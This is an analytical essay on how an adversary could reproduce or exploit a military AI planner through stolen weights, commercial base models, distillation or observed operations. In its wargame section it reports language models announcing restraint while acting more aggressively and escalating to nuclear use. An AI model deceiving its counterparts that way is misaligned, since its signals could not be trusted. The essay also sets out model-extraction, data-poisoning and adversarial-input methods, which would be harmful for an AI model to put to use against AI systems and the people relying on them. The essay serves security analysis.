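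Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, puts the probability that Chinese spies are already inside both companies at 90% in NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, and warns that they could take models at any time. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports that Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Even if Coxon is right about the spies, they may not have taken any weights.

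The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. A military that stole a planner would have a further reason to keep the theft secret, because in the convoy game the copy is worth more while the owner doesn't know about it. RAND's estimates of what each kind of attacker can do are also more than two years old, and AI has since made hacking easier. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds argued in a letter that defences are not keeping pace, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Some attacks that only states could manage in 2024 may now be possible for weaker groups.

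### What the weights would give a rival

A thief with the weights can query the model as often as it likes, and the owner has no log of the queries. At RAND's security level 3, by contrast, the owner limits how many queries one account can make and watches for suspicious ones. The computing cost would be small for a state. Running 300,000 invented situations ten times each, at 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) per run, would take 12 billion tokens. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the whole search would cost less than $60,000.

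The thief can also see the calculations inside the model, which researchers call white-box access. A rival might describe a situation with 1,000 numbers, such as the fuel at each airfield and the position of each ship, and want to know which of them would push the model towards committing its reserve too early. With queries alone, it could change one number at a time and compare the answers, which would take 1,001 queries. With the weights, it could work backwards through the network from the answer and calculate all 1,000 effects at once, using a few times the computation of a single run. This is less precise for language models, because words can't change by tiny amounts. The calculation suggests which words to replace, and the rival then has to test the replacements.

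White-box access helps with rare mistakes too. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole order is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A rival could supply the text of a disastrous order and calculate how likely the model was to write it, even if the answer was one in a million. It would need one run to do this, where waiting for the order to appear might take millions. However, the result applies only to that exact wording, after one particular chain of reasoning. To learn how often the planner makes the mistake in any form, the rival would still have to generate many plans. (Some commercial interfaces also report token probabilities, but an owner can withhold them.)

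If the rival also knows the planner's inputs and settings, it may be able to reproduce the planner's output exactly. With randomness switched off, the same input should lead to the same recommendation, and the copy would be the perfect surrogate from the convoy example. If the planner gets its random numbers from a software generator, a rival that knew the generator's starting value could reproduce those numbers too. But even with randomness switched off, different chips can round numbers slightly differently. This sometimes changes a close choice between two words, and the rest of the plan can then diverge.

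The weights might reveal some of the owner's training material. In an informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it. He makes an exception for a model trained on internal documents, because a thief might get it to repeat their contents, though a reader replied that this might not work in practice. A planner fine-tuned on classified plans would fall under this exception, so its owner would have to worry about a thief learning what the model had memorised as well as how it made decisions.

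### What the weights leave out

A rival that had only the weights would have to obtain or imitate the planner's other parts.

| Part of the planner | Do the weights contain it? | How a rival might fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Largely | Infer it from the structure of the weights |
| Effects of fine-tuning | Only in the tuned version | Steal that version as well as the base |
| Standing instructions | No | Steal the text or guess it |
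| Doctrine and manuals | Only traces, if used in training | Use whatever is public |
| Simulator | No | Build or buy a similar one |
| Live intelligence | No | Invent inputs, or stage real ones |
| Randomness settings | No | Test a range of values |
| The officers' judgement | No | Watch how they behave in exercises |

The standing instructions are probably the most damaging thing for stolen weights to lack, relative to their size, as COA-GPT's single page of instructions suggests. A rival that couldn't get the text might write a few dozen plausible versions and keep only the exploits that worked under nearly all of them. It would miss any exploit that depended on the real wording, but the exploits it kept would be less likely to depend on a bad guess.

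A page of instructions is also much easier to steal than terabytes of weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find a similar problem with developers' knowledge of the techniques behind AI models. This knowledge exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. They identify 44 ways to obtain it, and the experts they consulted rated human spying as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. They mainly recommend dividing up the information so that few people know all of it. They also define five security levels for this knowledge, in addition to the levels for weights, and expect levels 4 and 5 to disrupt daily work even more than the same levels do for weights.

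Banerjee suspects that a thief who reached a company's weights would probably have taken many of its other secrets too. This seems plausible for a single company, but a military planner may be spread across several organizations, with its base weights at an AI developer, its tuned version and instructions with a contractor, and its reference documents on several military networks. A thief who stole only from the developer would get a good copy of the base model but a rather poor copy of the planner.

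### Planners within the enemy's reach

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state tries to steal the weights secretly. In a war, the enemy could instead capture a computer that runs the planner. Commanders who rely on a distant data centre lose their planner if the enemy jams or cuts the link, so they may want a copy aboard a ship, in a headquarters vehicle or at an allied base. None of these places would easily meet the draft level 5 standard, which calls for shielded racks, entrances that stop one person from following another inside, and a rule against working alone in the most sensitive areas.

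Encryption protects the weights well if the enemy captures the machine switched off and the key is stored elsewhere. A running machine is more exposed because the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent even the machine's operator from reading them. Its requirements, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, include memory isolated in hardware and a cryptographic check on the running software. In a design by the chipmaker NVIDIA, a developer delivers its model encrypted to a customer's own computers, and an automatic check verifies the hardware and software there. But Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips don't include physical attacks among the threats they plan for, and an enemy laboratory could open up a captured machine and work on it for as long as it liked.

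If a forward machine has to fetch its decryption key from home each time it starts, jamming can keep it from starting. If it stores the key, the enemy may capture both. A key that expires after a few days would be a compromise, but until it expires, a captor might be able to query the machine even without extracting the weights.

A rival could learn more from a captured machine than from a break-in at the developer. The machine would probably hold the tuned model, the instructions, the reference documents and the settings, all in working order. It might also hold records of real situations and the planner's recommendations in each, which the rival could use to check whether its surrogate gave the same answers.

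An owner is more likely to notice a missing machine that holds the weights than copied files, and can then change the model or its instructions. A machine captured in battle also gives the enemy only days or weeks to search for exploits, while a peacetime theft might give it a year. The worst loss for the owner would be one it didn't recognize as a theft, such as a machine that a technician sold and reported as destroyed. An owner could limit the damage by putting a smaller model in forward units and keeping its main planner at home. But if a contractor built both on the same base model, the captured one might still share some of the main planner's mistakes.

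## What can a rival learn from the commercial models beneath a planner?

A rival that can't steal a planner may be able to pay for access to the commercial model it runs on. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial generative AI, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added approved versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to add Claude, before the ban on Anthropic's products. Anthropic had insisted on terms barring the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. A federal judge has since called the Pentagon's actions against the company "illegal and baseless", so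 the portal's list of models may change again.

A rival could reasonably guess that some classified planners use the same families of models as GenAI.mil. The military version of ChatGPT supports document-heavy planning and logistics work, and COA-GPT needed little more than a commercial model, a page of instructions and a simulator. But GenAI.mil isn't itself a planner, and its models are approved for sensitive but unclassified data, while a war plan would normally be on a more restricted network.

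Chinese military researchers have built on American models as well. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang report on ChatBIT, which six researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. They fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on 100,000 military dialogue records to process intelligence and answer questions. Meta called that version outdated. The researchers hoped to explore strategic planning and command decision-making later, but the paper doesn't say whether the army ever used ChatBIT.

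Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because 100,000 records are "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens in a model's original training. If she was right, an analyst could learn a lot about ChatBIT from plain Llama. The same applies to newer Chinese systems. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, published by Just Security, cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, documenting dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek has released models openly, so an American analyst could examine their weights without stealing anything.

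### What a vendor list gives away

Suppose a rival has 40 models to consider as possible bases for a planner, and a press release naming the suppliers cuts that to ten, counting different versions. The rival can then run the same invented situations through all ten and look for mistakes that most of them share. It still won't know the planner's exact version, settings or instructions, but it will have a much better place to start than a model chosen at random.

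Researchers who study model copying treat knowledge of the base model as useful to an attacker. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) includes a public base model, the architecture and the training data among the things an attacker may know about its target. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites evidence that an attacker can copy a model without knowing its architecture, but that knowing it raises the copy's fidelity.

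Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that commercial base models give adversaries more ways to attack a military system. Whether a commercial model's weights are open or closed, adversaries can query it and develop inputs that make it produce errors or ignore its safety rules. They may also be able to tamper with the model before the military gets it, by planting material on websites that developers use for training, or through the many people who label data and rate answers. Developers can't trace all of this data and labour, although military systems normally require such tracing. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that states may have to keep military AI separate from commercial models, and quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use.

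Their argument is plausible, but they don't test it on a military system. They say that attacks can always be constructed that work across all existing base models, so an attack could survive both fine-tuning and added safeguards. That strong claim rests on a citation, and it concerns crafted inputs, which an attacker has to get into the system. A string of odd characters that confuses Gemini would be useless against a planner that receives only formatted reports from sensors and staff. A misleading movement of ships could reach that planner through its normal inputs, but nobody appears to have shown that errors of this kind carry over between models in the same way.

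### How much of the base survives fine-tuning?

A common way to fine-tune a model leaves all of its original weights in place. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe this method, which is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of matrices, or tables of numbers. For each matrix W₀ that the developer wants to adjust, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

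W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here r is the rank, the width of the thin matrices, and α controls the size of the adjustment. If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain only 65,536, or 0.4% as many, so a contractor's changes can fit into a small separate file.

Small adjustments can have large and unexpected effects on a planner's behaviour, even if a planner fine-tuned in this way is 99.6% the same as its base. Nief and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on many others. A contractor that trained a model to write better logistics orders might therefore also change how the model responds to a threatened landing.

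No published study seems to have checked whether a mistake found in a commercial model persists in a military planner built on it. Some mistakes are probably more likely to persist than others, because fine-tuning corrects errors that appear in the training examples. A planner trained on thousands of convoy problems may no longer make the base model's usual mistakes with convoys. A mistake that appears only when tankers are scarce, a port is closed and a landing force is gathering in the north is less likely to have come up in training. If it didn't come up, fine-tuning could have removed it only by accident.

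A rival that doesn't know how the planner was fine-tuned could use the same approach as for unknown instructions. It could make 20 versions of the base model, fine-tuned on public doctrine, old exercises and invented staff problems, and keep only the exploits that work on nearly all of them. It could do this on its own computers if the model is open-weight. Some closed models can also be fine-tuned. OpenAI, for example, has offered customers fine-tuning of GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but it would then hold the rival's training material.

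### Wargames between language models

Knowing the supplier helps a rival only if different models behave differently in a war. Experiments since 2024 suggest that they do. That year, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, also in 2024, and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

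In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each side also announced a move, which could differ from the one it chose. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne assigned to each option, which went up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Each model could see its opponent's past moves, with older ones fading from memory.

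| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.)

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. In games without one, it usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. When the scenario set a time limit, the median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175, roughly nuclear posturing, to 900, above a strategic nuclear threat. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which one of the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Just before the strike, Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through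 on threats and predicted a conventional attack.

This is a good argument for having the model itself. Gemini based its forecast on what GPT-5.2 had done so far, and nothing in the game had yet shown how GPT-5.2 would behave on the final turn. A rival with access to GPT-5.2 could have given it the same crisis with 15 turns left, then five, then one, and seen when its choices changed. The rival could also have found a weakness in Claude's play. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Claude's opponents didn't adapt, though the pattern was visible in their records of the game.

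Some of these patterns may outlast a particular model version. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 decisions by earlier models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents punished them for it, while Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. Payne sees striking parallels with the nuclear games. A rival that could no longer get the exact version a planner uses might therefore still learn something from an older or newer one.

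But these samples are small, and GPT-5.2's record without deadlines comes from only four games against other models. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The models received descriptions of the leaders they were playing, one of whom was supposed to be unpredictable, so some of their apparent character may have come from the instructions. Nobody had fine-tuned these models for military work, and a planner drafts orders for a commander rather than deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

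A rival that knows a model's tendencies, such as GPT-5.2's tendency to escalate when time is short, knows where to look for a weakness. It would still have to find a situation in which a planner built on that model reliably commits its reserve to the wrong place. Switching suppliers wouldn't remove every tendency, since none of Payne's three models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

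### How distillation works

A rival can search a commercial model for weaknesses by asking it questions, but the provider sees every question and can close the account. The provider can also withdraw a version that a planner on an isolated network might still be using. To avoid these problems, the rival can try to copy the model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

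The copier first writes many prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as planning a landing or moving a convoy. It sends them to the teacher and collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. After removing badly formatted or useless answers, it trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers, adjusting the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more likely. It then tests the student on new prompts and writes more prompts wherever the results are poor.

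Suppose that the teacher, in a certain situation, gives a probability of 0.7 to committing the reserve and 0.3 to holding it back. If the student gives these options probabilities q and 1 − q, training tries to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)].

For a student that is undecided (q = 0.5), the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.61 at q = 0.7 and rises to 0.76 at q = 0.9. The loss is lowest when the student's probability matches the teacher's. A language model repeats this calculation for each token. But many providers reveal only the text, so the student sees "commit" one time and "hold" another. The copier then needs many samples to reproduce the 70%, and is unlikely to have enough for rare situations.

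AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distillation is controversial when a company does it to a competitor's model without permission.

### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The post attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. The companies allegedly bought access through proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers, which gave it scores for training its own model.

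The search in the previous section runs 300,000 situations ten times each, which takes 3 million queries. If Anthropic's count is right, Moonshot sent more than that to a commercial model whose owner was trying to keep it out. A military could presumably do the same, and the planner's owner would see none of the queries, because they would all go to the commercial provider. But the provider might notice. Anthropic said it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers, and millions of questions about defending one strait would be revealing.

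On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made broader accusations in a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models to train its Kimi models. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* distinguishes from government direction. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that the agencies' advice to American developers includes improving detection, sharing intelligence and changing the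 responses they give suspected copiers.

A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, carried by Military Times in July 2026, found that researchers linked to the armed forces widely used distillation. In one case, researchers in Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered foreign models unsuitable for classified work, so they trained a Chinese model that could run inside military networks, using summaries of military source code generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that monitors social media.

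Some of the 80 documents don't concern American models. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for target recognition at sea. The report doesn't identify either model as American, and none of the cases it describes involves a copy of another country's planner.

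China rejects the accusations and says American firms have used similar practices. It also accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism". Moonshot denied using distillation to build Kimi K3 and credited its own innovations. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

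The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. Outsiders can't check most of the account records behind its claims. Even so, the advisory is unusually specific about which company copied which model, and the military papers are the researchers' own descriptions of their work. But Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability the copiers gain from a campaign.

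### Copying skill is not copying mistakes

Companies that copy another company's model want the copy to perform well. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House official's complaint that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American capabilities at a fraction of the cost. A rival looking for weaknesses to exploit would have little use for such a model unless it also made the planner's mistakes.

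Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a copy's accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. They describe copying for accuracy as theft and copying for fidelity as reconnaissance for a later attack.

Suppose a planner faces 100 situations with two options each and chooses correctly in 80. A perfect copy in the commercial sense would choose correctly in all 100, so it would agree with the planner 80% of the time and make none of its 20 mistakes. A second copy matches 72 of the planner's right decisions and 16 of its wrong ones. It chooses correctly only 76 times, fewer than either of the others, but its fidelity, or rate of agreement with the planner, is 88%. A rival that examined this copy's 24 mistakes would find 16 that the real planner also makes, along with eight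 false leads.

Distillers who want a capable model have good reason not to copy the teacher faithfully. They keep the teacher's best answers and throw away the bad ones, which a military rival would want to keep. They also switch to the newest model. Anthropic says that when it released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. A rival studying a planner would stay with the version inside that planner, even if it was two years old. A distilled model also picks up only some of its teacher's abilities. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation is best understood as transferring selected capabilities.

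High agreement between a copy and the original can also be misleading. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They first trained a model on a tenth of a public set of pictures with ordinary labels, without consulting the original. Its fidelity was already 85%, on a measure that counts a model's five best guesses. When they used the original's answers as labels instead, fidelity rose only to 86.4%. Most of the agreement came from both models being fairly good at recognising pictures. Two competent military planners would similarly agree on most ordinary situations, even if neither was a copy of the other.

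A second experiment tested copies on the cases that matter more to an attacker. The researchers copied a small model that sorts pictures of clothing into categories, using the original's whole training set. The copies agreed with the original on about 93% of ordinary pictures, but only 67% of adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes calculated to cause mistakes, and 60% of random noise images. Even when the copier also used the same random starting weights and the same order of training examples, agreement on adversarial examples was only 74%. Tiny differences in how the graphics chips carried out the calculations were enough to produce a different model.

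Those were small image classifiers, and changing a few pixels is not much like a feint with real ships. But if the pattern held for planners, a rival's surrogate could agree with the planner on 93% of routine problems and still be unreliable in the strange situations where exploits are most likely.

Rare mistakes may be hard to copy for a mathematical reason. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a network can behave normally on all but a tiny fraction of its inputs. If each input can take 256 values, a copier may need on the order of 256⁴ queries, or about 4 billion, to exactly reproduce a network with just 12 units in its middle layer. This is a worst case, and a real planner may not resemble it. It applies to copiers who see only the model's answers, so a thief who has the weights avoids the problem completely.

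A copier can also recover the weights of some very small networks without stealing them. The same researchers did this for networks with one hidden layer by finding the inputs at which each unit switches on and calculating the weights from how the output changed there. Their method needed extremely precise numerical outputs, whereas commercial language models usually return only text and have many more layers.

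### When the copy and the planner share a base

The rival might achieve fidelity more easily by starting from the planner's own base model. In Jagielski's clothing experiment, giving the copy the original's random starting weights, but not the order of its training examples, didn't raise fidelity on adversarial examples. Two planners with the same base share much more than random starting weights, because most of the training happens before anyone adapts the base.

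Experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggest that a shared base model may also let hidden traits pass from teacher to student. As Nief and colleagues describe the procedure, the experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They remove any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts as the same model without the instruction. After fine-tuning, it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although nothing in its training data mentions cats.

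Distillation may copy more than skill. If a model can learn a preference for cats from another model's list of numbers, a copy trained on a planner's convoy schedules might learn the planner's tendency to commit its reserve too early, even if the schedules are sensible. A rival with the right base model could then pick up some of the planner's mistakes without seeing an example of them.

But the effect looks too fragile for a rival to rely on. When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on open-weight models, the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA adjustment. Love of cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and love of eagles at rank 64, while love of dolphins didn't pass at all. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the student's weights, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1. They therefore regard it as an artefact of LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes its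 models, so this may not explain why Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in them.

The standing instructions mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues trained one student, based on Alibaba's Qwen model, with an opening line that called it ChatGPT. With that line in place, the student gave "wolf" as its favourite animal in up to 98% of its replies, against 9% before training. With Qwen's usual opening line, it did so less than 1% of the time. A rival could therefore miss one of the planner's strongest tendencies because of a single wrong sentence in the surrogate's instructions.

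A favourite animal is also a much simpler trait than a mistake that appears only under a particular combination of fuel, weather and enemy movements. The rival would struggle to tell from the student alone whether it had learned such a mistake. The rival would need to compare the student with some real decisions by the planner, preferably including a few bad ones.

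## Can a planner be reconstructed from the operations it directs?

A planner's decisions become visible when forces carry them out. A rival with satellites and radar can record the movements of ships and aircraft, along with the situation that preceded them. With enough of these records, it could train a surrogate without stealing anything or buying access to a commercial model. The surrogate would probably be much less faithful than a copy made from stolen weights. But the records would cover the behaviour of the whole force, including the judgement of its officers, which is not in the weights.

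### Copying actions or inferring goals

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which means training a model to reproduce decisions recorded from another agent. Each entry in the record pairs a situation s, such as the weather and the positions of nearby ships, with the action a that followed. The rival adjusts its model to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising

L = −Σ ln π(a | s),

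where π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s. This is essentially the loss used in distillation. A distiller can write its own questions, though, while an observer has to take whatever situations come up.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from actions. The rival looks for a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that would make the recorded actions the best ones available. It can then calculate what a planner with those goals would do in an unrecorded situation.

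Several goals can fit the same record of operations. Suppose that a planner scores each route by adding up expected ship losses and days at sea, with weight w on the losses and 1 − w on the days, and picks the route with the lower total. On average, a convoy loses one ship and takes two days on the southern route, and loses three ships and takes four days on the northern route. The planner goes south whatever w is, so a rival can't tell whether its goal is to save ships or to save time, however many convoys it observes under these conditions. Now suppose a minefield forces a detour that lengthens the southern route to six days. The planner goes south if w is above 0.5 and north if w is below 0.5, so seeing which route a single convoy takes rules out half of the possible weights.

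*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the general point to Ng and Russell, who introduced the method and noted that infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with the behaviour observed in one environment. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more than one reward function usually fits even with unlimited data, but this often doesn't matter because they may all lead to the same outcome in the intended application. A rival that only wanted to predict convoys in normal conditions could ignore w.

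A rival preparing for a war needs to know the planner's goals well enough to predict what it will do in new situations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions produce the same best behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant, so any other difference could affect the planner's behaviour once the task changes. Watching the planner under varied conditions therefore helps. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, observing two agents with the same goals is enough to identify those goals, up to a constant, if the agents face different dynamics or discount future rewards differently. Two fleets that use the same planner in different seas might come close to meeting these conditions.

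A more serious problem for a rival looking for exploits is that inverse reinforcement learning, in its basic form, assumes the agent behaves optimally for its goals. If the planner wastes its reserve because of an error, the method will tend to infer a preference for committing reserves early. The resulting surrogate might repeat the error in similar situations but behave quite differently from the planner in others.

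### What an observer would be missing

Major operations are rare, so the record may be short. Say that a planner launches fighters at one in three unidentified aircraft, choosing at random, and the rival wants to estimate this share to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. The usual formula gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.1² = 3.84 × (1/3)(2/3) / 0.01 ≈ 86.

These 86 observations have to be comparable. If the planner treats day and night, clear and cloudy skies, and fighters and bombers differently, there are eight kinds of situation, and the rival needs 688 observations to estimate them all. If the owner changes the base model halfway through, the rival may have to start again. A rough estimate is much cheaper, since 22 observations are enough to get within 0.2. (If one in three happens to be the optimal frequency, as in the convoy example, even an exact estimate gains the rival nothing.)

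An exploit may depend on a combination of circumstances that comes up in only one operation out of 100. Whoever is copying the planner would have to watch 299 operations to have a 95% chance of seeing that combination at least once. One sighting wouldn't be enough to tell whether the planner reliably makes an exploitable mistake in those circumstances.

More observations don't make up for inputs that the observer can't see. For example, a planner might launch fighters only on days when a tanker aircraft is ready to refuel them, and always on those days, which are seven out of ten. An observer who can't see the tanker would see launches on 70% of days, apparently at random. Always predicting a launch would be right 70% of the time, and more watching wouldn't improve on that, although anyone who knew when the tanker was ready could predict every launch. The observer might find a visible clue,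 such as lights at the tanker base, but the clue would stop working if the base changed its routine.

The operations a rival observes also depend on officers' decisions and on friction. Suppose that the planner always recommends committing the reserve early in a certain situation, that officers agree three times in four, and that the order arrives in time on 80% of those occasions. The rival sees an early commitment 60% of the time. It can't tell this planner from one that recommends the move 60% of the time and is always followed. In peacetime the distinction may not matter, because the rival has to fight the force as a whole, and its estimate of how often the force commits early is correct. But if officers under attack accept the recommendation 95% of the time, the share rises to 76%, and the rival could predict that only if it knew why the share had been 60%.

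Wartime situations may also be unlike anything in the peacetime record. A planner that has only scheduled patrols with every port open leaves no evidence of how it would respond to losing two ports and half its tankers. A copy made by behavioural cloning will still produce an answer for that situation, but the rival couldn't tell from the peacetime data whether the real planner would do the same.

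### How errors build up

A surrogate can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. If it matches 90% of single decisions and its errors are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of matching ten in a row. To match ten in a row 90% of the time, it would need to match about 99% of single decisions.

The errors may well not be independent. If they are concentrated in a few unusual campaigns, the surrogate would predict whole campaigns correctly more than 35% of the time. One error might also cause another. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a convoy will go north on Monday, it will predict Tuesday's escort orders for a convoy in the wrong place.

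Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use a result by Ross and Bagnell to explain how much worse a copy can perform than the original. Let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations that the original meets, and T the number of decisions. If each decision carries a penalty of at most 1, the copy's total penalty exceeds the original's by about T²ε in the worst case, so doubling the number of decisions can quadruple the gap. This happens because the copy's first mistake may put it in a situation that the original never reached. The record then contains no example of what to do next, and the copy may go on making mistakes until the end.

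Ross and colleagues credit Kääriäinen with a formula for the average number of mistakes when each output depends on the one before. Suppose the right decision is always to repeat the previous one, and the copy gets this wrong 1% of the time. If someone corrects the previous decision each time, the copy makes half a mistake on average over 50 decisions. Without these corrections, it repeats a wrong decision until a second slip reverses it, and the formula gives an average of 9.4 mistakes.

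A rival at war could do some of this correcting. If it can see what the defending force did on Monday, it can enter the true position before predicting Tuesday. Compounding errors are more of a problem when the rival plans an operation in advance that depends on a long chain of responses. If the errors are independent, a feint that relies on predicting three of the planner's decisions would work 73% of the time with the 90% surrogate, so the rival has reason to keep its schemes short.

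*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the growth isn't always quadratic. The gap between the copy's performance and the original's grows only in proportion to the number of decisions if four conditions hold. The original has to be deterministic, and it has to use one rule throughout instead of a separate rule for each step. The copier has to train with the logarithmic loss given above, and its set of candidate rules has to include the true one. If the total at stake in an operation is also fixed, however many decisions it involves, the gap doesn't depend on the number of decisions.

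The proof works by asking whether the copy and the original ever part ways during an operation. If they part ways in 5% of operations, the copy can lose at most 5% of the total at stake on average, however badly it behaves afterwards. With n recorded operations, a total stake of R, and M candidate rules, the extra cost is at most

8R ln(2M/δ) / n,

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Take operations of ten decisions worth one point each, a thousand candidate rules and a δ of 5%. To guarantee a loss of less than one point, the rival would need about 850 recorded operations. With a million candidates, it would need about 1,400. These are upper limits, and a copier could do better in practice. In the experiments by Foster and colleagues, which included a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make copies worse relative to the total reward.

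A military planner could break several of these conditions. If it is a language model that samples its answers, it isn't deterministic, and the number of recorded operations needed can again grow with the square of the number of decisions. The number can also grow this way if the planner follows unrelated rules in each phase of a campaign. If the planner relies on a tanker that the observer can't see, the observer's candidate rules don't include the true one. The guarantee also covers only operations like the recorded ones, so it would be of little use to a rival with only peacetime data.

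Ross and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, called DAgger. The copier runs its copy, records the situations the copy reaches, queries the original for its decision in each, and retrains the copy on the enlarged record. In favourable cases, where the original could recover from a mistake within a few steps, errors then grow roughly in proportion to the number of decisions. They tested it successfully on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. A copier with stolen weights could use the same method, but one that can only observe the original cannot query it.

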